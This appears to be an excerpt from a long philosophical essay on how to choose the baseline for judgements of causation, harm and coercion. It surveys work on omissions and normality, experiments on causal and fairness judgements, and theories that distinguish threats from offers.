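John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause of an event was the full set of conditions, and that we have no right to call one of them the cause. Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that Hart and Honoré believed the line between causes and mere conditions is often a matter of fact rather than of legal policy. Mill may be right about how fires work, but an investigator who lists every condition, including oxygen, hasn't identified what the owner should repair.

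### The gardener and the Queen

Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* begins with a gardener who fails to water your plant, which then dies. Most people would say that the gardener's failure caused the death. But the plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, and hardly anyone would blame its death on her. We can't distinguish the two omissions by considering only what would have happened otherwise.

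McGrath turns this into a dilemma: either omissions never cause anything, or they cause far more than common sense allows. In her version, Barry has promised to water Alice's plant and doesn't, while Carlos lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice. She tries several ways of telling Barry from Carlos before settling on one:

- Perhaps Barry was the person most likely to have saved the plant. But Larry promises to water plants because he wants to see them die. He was never likely to save one, and his failure is still a cause of its death.
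- Perhaps Barry had a moral duty. But an alarm clock that fails to ring can make its owner late, and alarm clocks have no duties.
- Perhaps it was reasonable to expect Barry to water the plant. But Larry could plant evidence that innocent Iris will do the watering. It would then be reasonable to expect her to, and her failure still wouldn't be a cause.

These failures lead McGrath to a broader idea, that what is normal is what is *supposed* to happen by some standard. People are supposed to keep their promises, hearts are supposed to pump blood and alarm clocks are supposed to ring on time. Her proposal, slightly simplified, is:

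*An omission causes an event if and only if both occur and, by some standard actually in force, the omitted act would have been a normal way for the event to be prevented.*

The gardener's job sets such a standard, and nothing in the situation makes it normal for the Queen to do the watering. McGrath's account requires only one such standard, even if another conflicts with it. Lying is normal for Larry, but the practice of promising sets a standard by which he was supposed to water the plant, so his failure counts as a cause.

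This generosity with standards may be a weakness. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that "double prevention", in which one thing stops another from preventing a result, provides counterexamples to accounts like this. In a mousetrap, for example, the bar snaps down because the catch is no longer holding it back. The absence of the catch seems to be a cause, yet that is how mousetraps are supposed to work. McGrath could reply that the catch is in place nearly all the time and that this regularity also sets a standard. But if any regularity can set a standard, it's hard to find an omission that doesn't break one.

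In *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), Beebee objects to making causation depend on norms. If two people disagree about whether a drug company could have foreseen a side effect, then on a view like McGrath's they must also disagree about whether its failure to warn patients caused the patients' illness. Beebee thinks causal facts can't depend on such things, and she concludes that absences never cause anything. On her view, the plant died *because* the gardener didn't water it, but this explains the death without naming a cause, and norms only affect which explanations are worth giving.

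Beebee's objection has some force against a theory of causation, but less against a theory of harm, which already depends on judgements about what is good for people. Even if she is right, she still uses normality to explain why we mention the gardener and not the Queen.

### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern, a computer scientist, and Hitchcock, a philosopher, turned this idea into a formal method. They apply it to a neighbour who fails to water some flowers in hot weather. The method works as follows when the gardener and the Queen replace the neighbour.

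1. Describe the case with variables that take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no, and an equation that links them. Here, *dies = hot × (1 − gardener waters) × (1 − Queen waters)*. The plant dies only if it is hot and neither of them waters it.
2. For each candidate cause, find a "witness", which is a possible world where that candidate is different and the plant lives.
3. Rank the worlds by normality. One world is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none have less typical ones. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two usually can't be compared.
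4. Discard any witness that isn't at least as normal as the actual world. A candidate with no witness left is not a cause.
5. Grade the remaining candidates by their most normal witness. The more normal it is, the more willing people should be to call that candidate the cause.

Suppose that cool weather is typical, that the gardener typically waters the plant and that the Queen typically doesn't.

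| World | Hot | Gardener waters | Queen waters | Plant dies | Compared with the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Witness for the heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more normal |
| Witness for the gardener's failure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | more normal |
| Witness for the Queen's failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | less normal |

The heat and the gardener's failure are causes, but the Queen's failure is not. The gardener and the Queen have the same role in the equation, so the difference between them comes entirely from the ranking.

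The method also handles preemption, as when an assassin poisons a drink that a backup would otherwise have poisoned. Halpern and Hitchcock allow a witness to hold some facts fixed, including the fact that the backup did nothing. In the resulting world, which is more normal than the actual one, nobody poisons the drink and the victim lives, so the assassin caused the death. By the same reasoning, the gangster in Rival Gangs is a cause of the politician's death. If we use the witness as the baseline, he also harmed the politician, a conclusion the inaction baseline cannot support.

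The same reasoning wrongly implies that the bystander in Near Accident harmed the pedestrian overall. A world with no shove and no collision is also more normal than the actual one, and the pedestrian is better off there than with a skinned knee. So a witness can help to show who caused an injury, but it isn't a reliable baseline for overall harm.

The ranking has to come from outside the method. Halpern and Hitchcock show that the method can represent several rival views about omissions. Someone who thinks omissions are never causes can rank not acting as always more normal than acting. Someone who thinks they always are can rank a world where a stranger waters the flowers as no less normal than the actual one. Halpern and Hitchcock want this flexibility. They regard the equations as objective but accept that the ranking may depend on values and context. We can use their method to find exactly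 where two people disagree about the gardener, but not to decide which of them is right.

### Blindness and X-ray vision

Normality also seems to affect which conditions count as harms. Kahane and Savulescu (2012), in *The Concept of Harm and the Significance of Normality*, compare two lists. The first contains blindness, paraplegia, severe intellectual impairment and death in one's twenties. The second contains having an IQ below 160, lacking great artistic talent and dying before 130. All of these arguably make a life go worse than it otherwise would, so they all count as harms on a counterfactual baseline. Yet most people think only the first list contains serious harms, and it sounds absurd to say that lacking X-ray vision harms us.

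The obvious explanation is that human beings naturally see and do not naturally see through walls. Kahane and Savulescu reject it, because they think evolution is a blind process whose results have no moral authority. The difficulty is then to separate the lists in some other way, and they argue that the likeliest attempts fail:

- Blindness might seem positively bad, and the lack of telepathy merely the absence of a benefit. But blindness too is bad only because it deprives people of things.
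- Blindness often results from an actual disorder. But very low intelligence can be just one end of the ordinary range, and the processes that stop people living past 90 are as real as any disease.
- Sight is a realistic possibility and telepathy is not. But for some children blindness is certain from conception. If probability were what mattered, failing to win the lottery would be a greater misfortune than theirs.
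- The first list might make lives bad overall. But a healthy, wealthy and cheerful blind person probably has a better life than many people who can see.

It therefore seems that we must either give moral weight to biological normality or stop distinguishing blindness from the lack of superhuman powers. Kahane and Savulescu avoid this choice by appealing to *statistical* normality, which they think matters only indirectly. Blindness helps to explain why one person fares worse than another, but a lack of telepathy does not, because everyone lacks it. It is a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire. Blind people also miss opportunities that most others have, which gives them a stronger claim to scarce resources and, for similar reasons, to sympathy. But on this view there is no deep moral difference between conditions like blindness and the lack of superhuman powers. If we could make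 everyone's lives better by raising their intelligence, we would have the same kind of reason to do so as we have to cure blindness.

This avoids treating nature as an authority, but it makes the distinction depend on how other people are doing. Suppose a disease left nearly everyone blind. Generations later, blind people would have the same opportunities as most others, and blindness would no longer explain why one person fared worse than another. Kahane and Savulescu could say that the reason to find a cure was as strong as ever. That seems right, but it suggests that we can use statistical normality to decide whom to help first, not to determine who is harmed. *Toward a Critical Theory of Harm* (2016) is more sceptical. It argues that neither biological nor statistical normality can support the usual claim that amputating a limb would harm a person who wants it removed.

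### Which cases to compare with

Whether something is normal depends on which cases we compare it with (the reference class), and the idea of normality doesn't tell us which ones to use. In Beebee's example, Flora likes doing favours for her neighbours but always stops after a month or so. She waters a neighbour's orchids for thirty days, then stops, and they die. Stopping is abnormal compared with the previous thirty days but normal compared with her other favours.

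The choice of comparison group can matter a good deal in medicine. Sparrow, in *Harris, harmed states, and sexed bodies*, imagines a girl and a boy, both 14, whose doctors find that neither has a womb. Womb transplants are safe and available. Sparrow thinks the doctors would be negligent if they didn't offer one to the girl, but not if they didn't offer one to the boy. This verdict depends on comparing each patient with others of the same sex rather than with people in general. He uses the case against the bioethicist John Harris, who tried to define a "harmed condition" without relying on what is normal.

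Public arguments about blame can depend on the same choice. Clarke recounts in *Absence Causation for Causal Dispositionalists* that when the United Nations warned of famine in four countries in 2017, the Secretary General pointed to missing money and to warring parties who were blocking aid. Other reports pointed to drought. People who blame the missing money are comparing the famine with droughts in which donors pay, while those who blame the drought are comparing it with years of ordinary rain.

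The best reply is that the purpose of the question usually narrows the class. Halpern and Hitchcock note that a lawyer who claims a defendant caused some harm has to defend the choice of norms, which others can criticise. If we want to assess the bystander's conduct in Near Accident, the relevant class is pedestrians in the path of an oncoming car, and the bystander did well compared with them. The reply is less helpful with the gangster, because politicians with two gunmen after them usually die, so by comparison with that class he did no harm. To conclude that he did harm, we have to leave the rival out of the comparison, and we need a reason for that other than how often such politicians survive.

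### Habitual cruelty and habitual kindness

If the baseline is what usually happens to a particular person, regular abuse stops counting as harm. By that standard, a man who beats his wife every Friday leaves her no worse off than on a normal Friday, and he benefits her if one week he is too tired to do it. Robert Nozick's case of a slave whose owner beats him daily raises the same problem for distinguishing threats from offers.

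One option is to compare a beaten wife with wives in general, but where wife-beating is common, this baseline would not count the beating as a harm. Proper biological functioning is a firmer standard, since a broken rib is an injury however many people have one. But it covers only damage to the body and mind, so it misses the harm an employer does by regularly cheating staff of their wages.

McGrath's proposal gives the best reply. A bad habit doesn't cancel the other standards that apply, so Larry's record of lying is no excuse. Beebee, who rejects norms in causation, agrees that people judge this way. If an owner ignores a dog's eye disease and the dog goes blind, people still call the neglect a cause, even when they know that the owner always neglects the dog. Halpern and Hitchcock are less sure about a neighbour known to be unreliable. They suspect that people would see the neighbour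 as less of a cause of the flowers' death, because the homeowner should have asked someone else, but no less to blame. That doesn't help the violent husband's case, since his wife's injuries are just as bad when she expects them.

The opposite problem is that regular generosity becomes an obligation. In another of McGrath's cases, Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant he likes. One week he forgets, and the plant dies. McGrath counts his forgetting as a cause of its death because his own habit has set a standard. If we apply this to harm, someone who buys a colleague coffee every morning harms the colleague on the first morning they don't, while someone who has never bought anyone coffee harms nobody by not doing so.

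A defender can reply that whether ending a kindness is a harm depends on whether people have come to rely on it. Flora's neighbour might have paid someone to look after the orchids if Flora had never started. By stopping without warning, Flora leaves the neighbour worse off than if she had never helped, and it seems fair to call that a harm. She could have avoided it by giving notice. The colleague hasn't relied on the free coffee in this way and just goes without it. On this view, generous people may owe others a warning before they stop, but they don't have to keep giving indefinitely.

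This is a good reply, but it doesn't fit well with the reply about abuse. If breaking one standard is enough for harm, the husband harms his wife, but the colleague who stops buying coffee also does harm. To say that only the husband does harm, we have to let norms override habits in both cases, so that neither years of beatings nor years of free coffee change what anyone is owed. The baseline is then what people owe each other, regardless of what they usually do.

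## What people treat as the baseline in experiments

The debate over Knight, Batman and Bob's dog is full of claims about what most people would say. Psychologists and economists have asked people about similar cases, though usually about causes, normality and fair prices rather than harm. The answers are still relevant to baselines, because people making these judgements seem to compare what happened with some alternative. An experimenter can change one detail of a story to find out whether that alternative is what usually happens or what someone ought to have done.

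### The missing pens

The best-known experiment on how people judge causes, which Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008, is about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both do. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did.

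A simple counterfactual test can't explain this, since the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them hadn't taken one. Frequency can't explain it either, because both groups regularly took pens. The difference seems to be that only the professor broke a rule. Researchers have since found similar effects in many other stories and with other kinds of norm, including social conventions, statistical regularities and the way a machine is meant to work.

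Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, suggest that people run through alternative scenarios in their heads and that normal scenarios come to mind more often. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turn this idea into a measure of how strongly people will regard an act as a cause:

*causal strength = (chance of imagining the act absent × necessity) + (chance of imagining it present × sufficiency)*

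An act's necessity is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without it, had everything else stayed the same, and 0 if the outcome would have happened anyway. Its sufficiency is how likely it is to produce the outcome when the other acts in the story can vary, with normal acts more likely than abnormal ones.

Suppose people imagine someone taking a pen 80% of the time if the rules allow it and 20% of the time if they don't. Each act was necessary for the shortage, and each was sufficient only if the other person also took a pen. So the professor's score is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.96, and the assistant's is (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36.

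| Who may take pens | Professor's causal strength | Assistant's causal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Only the assistant | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Only the professor | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Neither | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When the professor breaks the rule, people judge the professor to be more of a cause and the assistant to be less of one, although the assistant's conduct is the same. Kominsky and colleagues, in *Causal Superseding*, reported in four experiments that one person's violation makes another person seem less of a cause. The table also implies that the two people's violations interact. Breaking the rule adds only 0.12 to the professor's score if the assistant may take a pen, but 0.48 if the assistant may not. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* tested two further predictions of the model on 1,008 people and found support for both.

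The formula gives the opposite result when either act would have been enough alone. Necessity is then 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the score equals the chance that people imagine the act, and the rule-breaker should seem less of a cause. Icard and colleagues found this in two experiments. This result is probably the best evidence for their explanation, because people who only wanted to condemn the rule-breaker would have no reason to give a lower rating.

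### Blame and the word "caused"

A wish to blame may still explain some of the results. In 2023, Güver and Kneer ran three preregistered experiments with 1,162 people, using norms that had nothing to do with the outcome, some of them silly. Participants still saw someone who broke such a norm as more of a cause of the outcome, even when they thought the outcome was equally foreseeable either way. It is as if Professor Smith seemed more to blame for the missing pens after breaking a department rule about ties. The pens would still be missing if the professor had worn the right tie, so it's hard to see how the choice of alternative scenario could produce this effect.

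But blame cannot fully explain the effect of norms, because norms also affect judgements about machine parts, which nobody blames, and about outcomes that haven't happened yet. Most likely, people imagine a world in which the rules are kept, and disapproval sometimes also distorts their answers.

*Two types of typicality* argues that when people say someone "caused" a problem, they typically mean something closer to "is responsible for it". If so, participants in the pen experiment were sensibly answering a question about responsibility, and their answers don't show that rules affect their view of what produced the shortage. This is a serious worry because much of the evidence comes from sentences of the form "X caused Y". The word "harm" is similarly ambiguous, since people often use it to suggest wrongdoing.

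One remedy is to ask about the counterfactual separately. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* did this for two agents, A and B, who both contributed to a death. On average, participants put the chance that the victim would still have died at 14.8% without A and 22.6% without B. They therefore thought A made slightly more difference, but they tended to rate B as more of a cause and more to blame. Evidently, people can judge what would have happened otherwise without letting that judgment determine who they think was the cause.

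### Between the average and the ideal

If people compare events with what is normal, it matters what they mean by "normal". Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people about twenty everyday quantities. About a third of them guessed the average, another third gave the ideal, and the rest said what was normal. Some of the mean answers were:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
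| Hours of television a person watches in a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies a person tells in a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Servings of vegetables a person eats in a month | 34.8 | 67.7 | 52.0 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late for an appointment | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Percentage of middle-school students who suffer bullying | 27.6 | 2.3 | 27.3 |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for fourteen of the twenty quantities, while Bear and Knobe would have expected about a third by chance. Both the average and the ideal helped to predict the normal amount, but the average had about twice the weight. Bear and Knobe had chosen these quantities because they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

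These are only correlations, so Bear and Knobe also taught 302 people about an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". Each person saw a hundred stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade from A to F for hunting. They varied which lengths were common and, separately, which earned the best grades. Both the common lengths and the best lengths influenced the answers when people adjusted a picture to look like a normal stagnar. When others were asked for an *average* stagnar, the answers did not shift towards the best lengths, so people had not simply misremembered the average. However, fewer than half of the "normal" answers were between the average and the ideal.

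This helps to explain why people switch so easily between the senses of "normal" that differed in the case of Rosa's dog. But it doesn't show that they use the blended figure to judge harm. By these answers, a doctor who keeps a patient waiting for 18 minutes is no later than normal but about 14 minutes later than ideal, and it isn't obvious which comparison the patient will make. Bullying is a much clearer case. Participants put the normal amount almost exactly at the average, but surely very few of them would say that bullies do no harm in a school with a normal amount of bullying.

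### Fair prices and fair wages

The economic evidence is closer to the case of the worker's bonus. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver between May 1984 and July 1985 and asked whether various business decisions were fair. They put questions meant for comparison to different people, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other.

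| What the firm does | People asked | Share calling it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| A hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm | 107 | 82% |
| A photocopying shop cuts its employee's wage from $9 to $7 an hour, because other shops now hire at $7 | 98 | 83% |
| The employee leaves, and the shop pays a replacement $7 | 125 | 27% |
| A house painter switches to landscaping, where pay is lower, and cuts the assistants' wages from $9 to $7 | 94 | 37% |
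| A car dealer starts charging $200 above list price for a scarce model | 130 | 71% |
| A car dealer stops selling a scarce model at $200 below list price | 123 | 42% |
| A company whose business has stopped growing cuts wages by 10% | 100 | 61% |
| A company in the same position drops its yearly 10% bonus | 98 | 20% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain the answers with the idea of a *reference transaction*, a relevant precedent that sets a reference price or wage for the customer or worker and a reference profit for the firm. The precedent is usually the last deal between the same two parties, unless its terms were explicitly temporary. When the parties have no history, it is the going rate. The photocopying shop may therefore pay a newcomer $7, the wage at other shops, but may not cut its current employee's wage to $7.

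The reference wage isn't simply the worker's previous wage. The painter's assistants and the photocopying employee both lose $2 an hour, but most people accept the assistants' cut because landscaping counts as a new transaction. Under a status quo baseline, the two cuts would count as equal losses.

According to Kahneman and colleagues, customers and workers are entitled to the reference terms, and the firm is entitled to its reference profit, so it may protect itself when its costs rise. When a grocer paid 30 cents more for each head of lettuce and raised the price by 30 cents, 79% of 101 people found this acceptable. But customers aren't entitled to a share of the firm's good luck. When the cost of making a table fell by $20, 53% of 100 people thought the factory could leave its price unchanged.

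Kahneman and colleagues think the reference transaction has this force "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just". Terms that people resent at first can become the precedent once people get used to them. In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky (2018) found experimentally that buyers used to high prices were more likely to think high prices fair than buyers used to low ones, and that employees used to high wages were more likely to think low wages unfair. This is good evidence that experience helps to set the reference point, though the study didn't repeat the original survey questions. Kahneman and colleagues thought their broad conclusions would probably hold outside urban Canada, but that the detailed rules might vary.

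The answers about cars and bonuses are harder to explain by what is usual. A buyer pays $200 more than before whether the dealer adds a surcharge or withdraws a discount. Kahneman and colleagues say that a discount makes the reference price ambiguous, so some people measure from the list price and see the loss of the discount as the end of a gain. Many people likewise seem to see a yearly bonus as an extra, however regularly the company has paid it. If so, they would not call the employer unfair for paying less than the usual bonus, although a normal-course baseline counts the shortfall of 6 as a harm.

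### From fairness to harm

Judging something unfair is different from judging it harmful. Kahneman and colleagues described a company that cuts its workers' wages by 5% during severe local unemployment. If the company had been making money, 77% of people called the cut unfair, but only 32% did if it had been losing money (195 people answered each version). The workers lose the same 5% in both versions. People who accepted the cut at the struggling company may have thought that it harmed the workers but was justified, or that it didn't harm them because they were no longer entitled to the old wage. The survey results don't show which view people held, and the two views belong to different theories of harm.

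The same difficulty affects experiments that have "harm" in their titles or materials. *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact* (2011) reports five experiments on harming one person for the sake of a greater good. Participants thought this more permissible when it left the victim no worse off, for example because the victim faced the same fate anyway. So people give weight to a counterfactual baseline when they judge permissibility. But the participants may still have thought that the agent harmed the victim, as many people do about Rival Gangs.

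*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* labels an unpleasant symptom "harm by omission" if a treatment would have removed it, and "harm by commission" if a treatment caused it. The first label assumes that withholding a benefit can be a harm, which the example of Batman's golf clubs puts in doubt. Participants' views about which treatments are ethical can't show whether they would accept that label.

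A direct test would be to give people one story and ask each person whether Robin suffered a harm, whether Batman harmed him, whether Batman did wrong, and how Robin would otherwise have fared. The answers would be evidence about the ordinary concept of harm. Studying ordinary concepts through laypeople's judgements is a common aim of experimental philosophy, as Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen explain in *Experimental Philosophy*. The answers would matter to both sides in the debate over the counterfactual account, because its critics rely on the claim that its verdicts sound wrong. If most people said that Batman harmed Robin, Bradley's objection would be much weaker.

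These findings would matter less to someone who wants to know which baseline a law or a moral duty should use, because people's reference points can depend on things that make little difference to anyone's well-being. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a company that cuts pay by 7% when there is no inflation, and 62% of 125 people called this unfair. Only 22% of 129 people called it unfair when the company instead raised pay by 5% with inflation at 12%. Yet the workers' pay buys about 7% less in the first case and 6% less in the second. Unless the workers have large fixed debts, which inflation makes easier to repay, a rule that protected them from only the first change would be hard to defend, however many people shared the intuition behind it.

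## Threats and offers, where the usual and the owed come apart

The firms in those surveys simply changed their prices and wages, but a firm can also make its terms depend on what someone does. Suppose the employer who promised the worker a bonus now says, "You'll get it only if you work on Sunday." A worker who refuses stays at 100. Relative to the worker's present 100, the employer is offering extra pay for extra work, but relative to the promised 107, the employer is threatening to break a promise.

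Philosophers have argued about cases like this since Robert Nozick published his essay "Coercion" in 1969. Their question is about coercion rather than harm, but they too have to choose whether the baseline is what usually happens or what people owe each other.

### Why a threat needs a baseline

Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Many theorists think that threats coerce and offers do not. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they don't comply, while an offer proposes to make them better off if they do. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that the two have the same form:

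*P will bring about consequence C if and only if Q does A.*

"Your money or your life" is robbery when it comes from a man with a gun, but it could be a life-saving offer from a drug company. To tell which it is, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. For the gunman's victim, that outcome is keeping the money and getting shot. People who keep their money don't normally get shot, so this is a threat. For a travel agent's customer, it is going without the holiday. People don't normally get free holidays, so the agent is making an offer. Some proposals combine a reward with a penalty, as when a gangster promises to double a witness's savings for silence and to burn down the witness's house otherwise. These "throffers" count as threats because the less welcome outcome is worse than the baseline.

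Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each of these words can refer to a prediction or to a moral standard. On either reading, the gunman is making a threat, because people don't usually shoot others for keeping their money and have no right to do so.

### The slave and the addict

In Nozick's two best-known cases, what usually happens differs from what is owed. In the first, an owner beats his slave every day, whatever the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a disagreeable task. In the second, a supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20. Today he will hand it over only if the addict also does something unpleasant.

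| | If the recipient refuses | What usually happens | Verdict | What morality requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | The owner beats him | The owner beats him | Offer | No beating, and no slavery | Threat |
| Addict | No dose | A dose for $20 | Threat | No dose | Offer |

Nozick thought that both men receive threats, so neither baseline gave him the right result in both cases. He proposed that when the two baselines differ, we use the one the recipient prefers, which is what morality requires for the slave and the usual deal for the addict.

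Since people choose the course they like better, this rule makes a proposal a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off, in their own eyes, than at least one of the two baselines. That makes threats very common, and Harry Frankfurt objected that a seller who merely raises a price would be threatening the customers. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, agrees that the price rise is not a threat if the customers can get a better price elsewhere, because the new price is then just unattractive. But usual terms sometimes matter even when nobody owes them. Zimmerman borrows a case from Daniel Lyons in which a donor threatens to end years of gifts to a college unless it admits more women. The college has no right to the money, yet the donor is surely making a threat.

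The rule also makes the verdict depend on seemingly irrelevant facts about the recipient. Suppose a second addict wants to quit and wishes the supplier would stop coming. This addict prefers the baseline with no drugs, so the proposal that was a threat to the first addict is an offer to the second, even though the second may still crave the dose and do the unpleasant task to get it.

Preferences are even less useful for deciding who suffers harm. If the first addict refuses and the supplier withholds the dose, the supplier has carried out a threat, but the addict may be better off without the drug. Whether something is a threat depends on what the person wants, but it harms them only if it reduces their well-being. The rule would also be too demanding in the bonus example. The worker prefers the usual bonus, which leads to 110, to the promised one, which leads to 107, so under the rule an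 employer who kept the promise exactly would do a harm of 3.

### Preferences all the time

Gorr (1986), in *Toward A Theory of Coercion*, denies that coercion is an essentially moral idea. If the recipient's preferences matter when the two baselines diverge, he sees no reason for them to matter less when the baselines agree, so he uses them to decide every case. The obvious difficulty is that customers would like free electricity, but a company that proposes to cut off those who don't pay is hardly coercing them.

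According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr counts only people's preferences that others not *do* something, so a shopkeeper who fails to give goods away makes no threat. This limit doesn't exclude the electricity case, because cutting off the supply is something the company does. Gorr also accepts that Smith's proposal to stop watching television for a fee is coercive if Jones strongly disapproves of his watching it. It is hard to see why Jones's disapproval should make the proposal coercive.

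His limit also causes trouble with broken agreements. Suppose you pay someone $5,000 for an important service, and on the day they demand another $5,000. If you refuse, they will do nothing, so they seem to make no threat. Gorr answers that by making the agreement, they started a sequence of events that will leave you with neither the money nor the service unless they act. This starts the comparison at the agreement, like starting it at the adoption in the case of Bob's dog.

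### The employer on the island

Zimmerman also wants a baseline free of moral claims. He thinks coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that a theory that starts from people's rights misidentifies why it is wrong. He therefore accepts that the slave owner makes an offer, since the slave would rather have the choice than the usual daily beating. But he thinks an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer some other starting position, that position is feasible, and the proposer is preventing the recipient from having it. On this view the owner's offer is coercive, since the slave would much rather be free and the owner is stopping him.

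Zimmerman uses a case from Stephen Stich to isolate the last condition. An employer kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island beach, and the next day offers him a terrible job in a factory there. The worker will starve if he refuses. The owner of the island's only other factory, who had no part in the kidnapping, gets to the beach first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks that both employers exploit the worker but only the kidnapper coerces him, because the worker would have had access to better jobs on the mainland if the kidnapper had not interfered.

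This comparison resembles Immerman's inaction baseline for harm. The kidnapper's job offer benefits the worker if we start from the beach, but if we start before the kidnapping, the kidnapper has left the worker much worse off than if he had done nothing to him. The rival has not harmed the worker from either starting point, though he may have failed to give help he owed.

Alexander, in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers*, objects that Zimmerman's test makes every offer coercive. Even an employer who paid Alexander $10,000 a week to teach would be coercing him, because Alexander would rather write himself cheques on the employer's account, and the employer prevents him. If Zimmerman excludes the cheques because the money belongs to the employer, he is relying on rights after all.

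In *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman replies that a proposer coerces people only if he stops them from getting the better position by their own efforts or with the help of others. Stopping them from taking what he has isn't enough. If the worker on the beach starts building a boat from driftwood and the second factory owner has it smashed, that owner becomes a coercer too. This handles the case of the cheques. But Zimmerman also counts an employer as a coercer if he refuses to sell a factory to a workers' cooperative when he would have sold it in the normal course of events. So when the better position depends on the proposer's property, whether he coerces still depends partly on what would normally happen.

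A pair of cases in *Coercive Wage Offers*, suggested by an editor, tests whether rights are really dispensable:

- You scrimp to buy a car that you need for work. Years later someone steals it and offers to return it if you do an unpleasant job.
- You steal the car that you need for work. Years later the owner finds it, takes it back, and offers it to you on the same terms.

In both cases, the person making the offer has removed you from a position you strongly prefer. The first offer looks coercive and the second doesn't, and the only obvious difference is who owns the car. Zimmerman says he isn't sure about the second case, and that we may have to give up a few intuitions for a good theory. The same difficulty arises for harm. If we measure harm against what you would have had without the other person's interference, the owner harmed you by taking the car back. To avoid that conclusion,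 we have to consider whose car it was.

Zimmerman's discussion of labour markets raises a further problem that applies equally to harm. In a perfectly competitive market, a worker who didn't get one employer's offer would get an identical one from another, so removing only that offer leaves the worker no worse off. But if we remove the whole *type* of act, offering the market wage, the worker might be much better off under some other economic system. Similarly, in Rival Gangs, the politician lives only if we remove every killing of that type. Nozick preferred to remove the single act when assessing threats of punishment, because nobody knows what a world without any punishment would be like. Zimmerman replies that where we do know, there is no objection to removing the type.

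### Rights and pressure

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the leading defence of a moral baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test for coercion has two parts. The proposer must threaten to make the recipient worse off than the recipient *ought* to be, often by violating a right, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone who signs a contract to escape a beating is therefore coerced, but someone who commits a murder to escape one is not, because refusing was the reasonable choice. Under the first part, the proposal to the slave is a threat, as Nozick held, and the supplier's proposal is an offer unless the addict has a right to the drug on the old terms.

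Under Wertheimer's test, whether a proposal is a threat can also depend on duties to help. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on his work, describes someone who will save a drowning swimmer only for $10,000. If the baseline is what would happen without the rescuer, this is an offer, because the swimmer would otherwise drown. If the baseline is what the rescuer ought to do, and the rescuer has a duty to save the swimmer for free, it is a threat. Many people would say that a passing stranger has this duty when the rescue is easy, but it is less clear that the swimmer has a *right* to be rescued. If rights set the baseline and the swimmer has no such right, the stranger's proposal is not a threat, however high the price.

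Joel Feinberg tried to identify coercion without a baseline, by how much pressure a proposal puts on someone's will. The pressure depends on how unwelcome the alternatives are to that person. In his best-known case, a millionaire will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg calls this a coercive offer, although the millionaire didn't cause her plight and has given her an option she didn't have.

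Judging coercion by how much pressure a person feels fits the millionaire case well, but it also makes any sufficiently tempting offer coercive, as well as a threat to pat someone on the back if that person dreads it enough. A theorist of harm cannot use this approach to avoid choosing a baseline, because people can feel intense pressure without losing anything, and the victim of a hidden fraud can lose a great deal while feeling no pressure.

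### Circles and police officers

Critics of moral baselines argue that people usually object to an act because it is coercive, whereas a moral baseline requires us to know that someone is acting wrongly before we can call the act coercive. Zimmerman's example is the old dispute about wages. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else has acted within their rights. Socialists and defenders of the market thought they were arguing about freedom, but on Nozick's view they must first settle who has a right to what. Zimmerman doubts that anyone would still care about coercion once they had settled that.

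*Legal and Extra Legal Voluntariness* replies by defending a test based on duress in contract law. An agreement is involuntary if one party is compelled to make it and the other does wrong by compelling them. The two conditions must be independent, so a proposal can't be wrong *merely* because it compels. The slave case meets this requirement, since beating people is wrong whether or not anyone uses it as a threat. This answers the charge of circularity. It also partly answers Zimmerman, because knowing that a threat is wrong doesn't tell us whether it left anyone a reasonable choice. But the test can't support the claim that an act is wrong *only* because it coerces. Theories that define harm by what people owe each other face a similar charge of circularity, which is more serious if harm is supposed to explain why an act is wrong.

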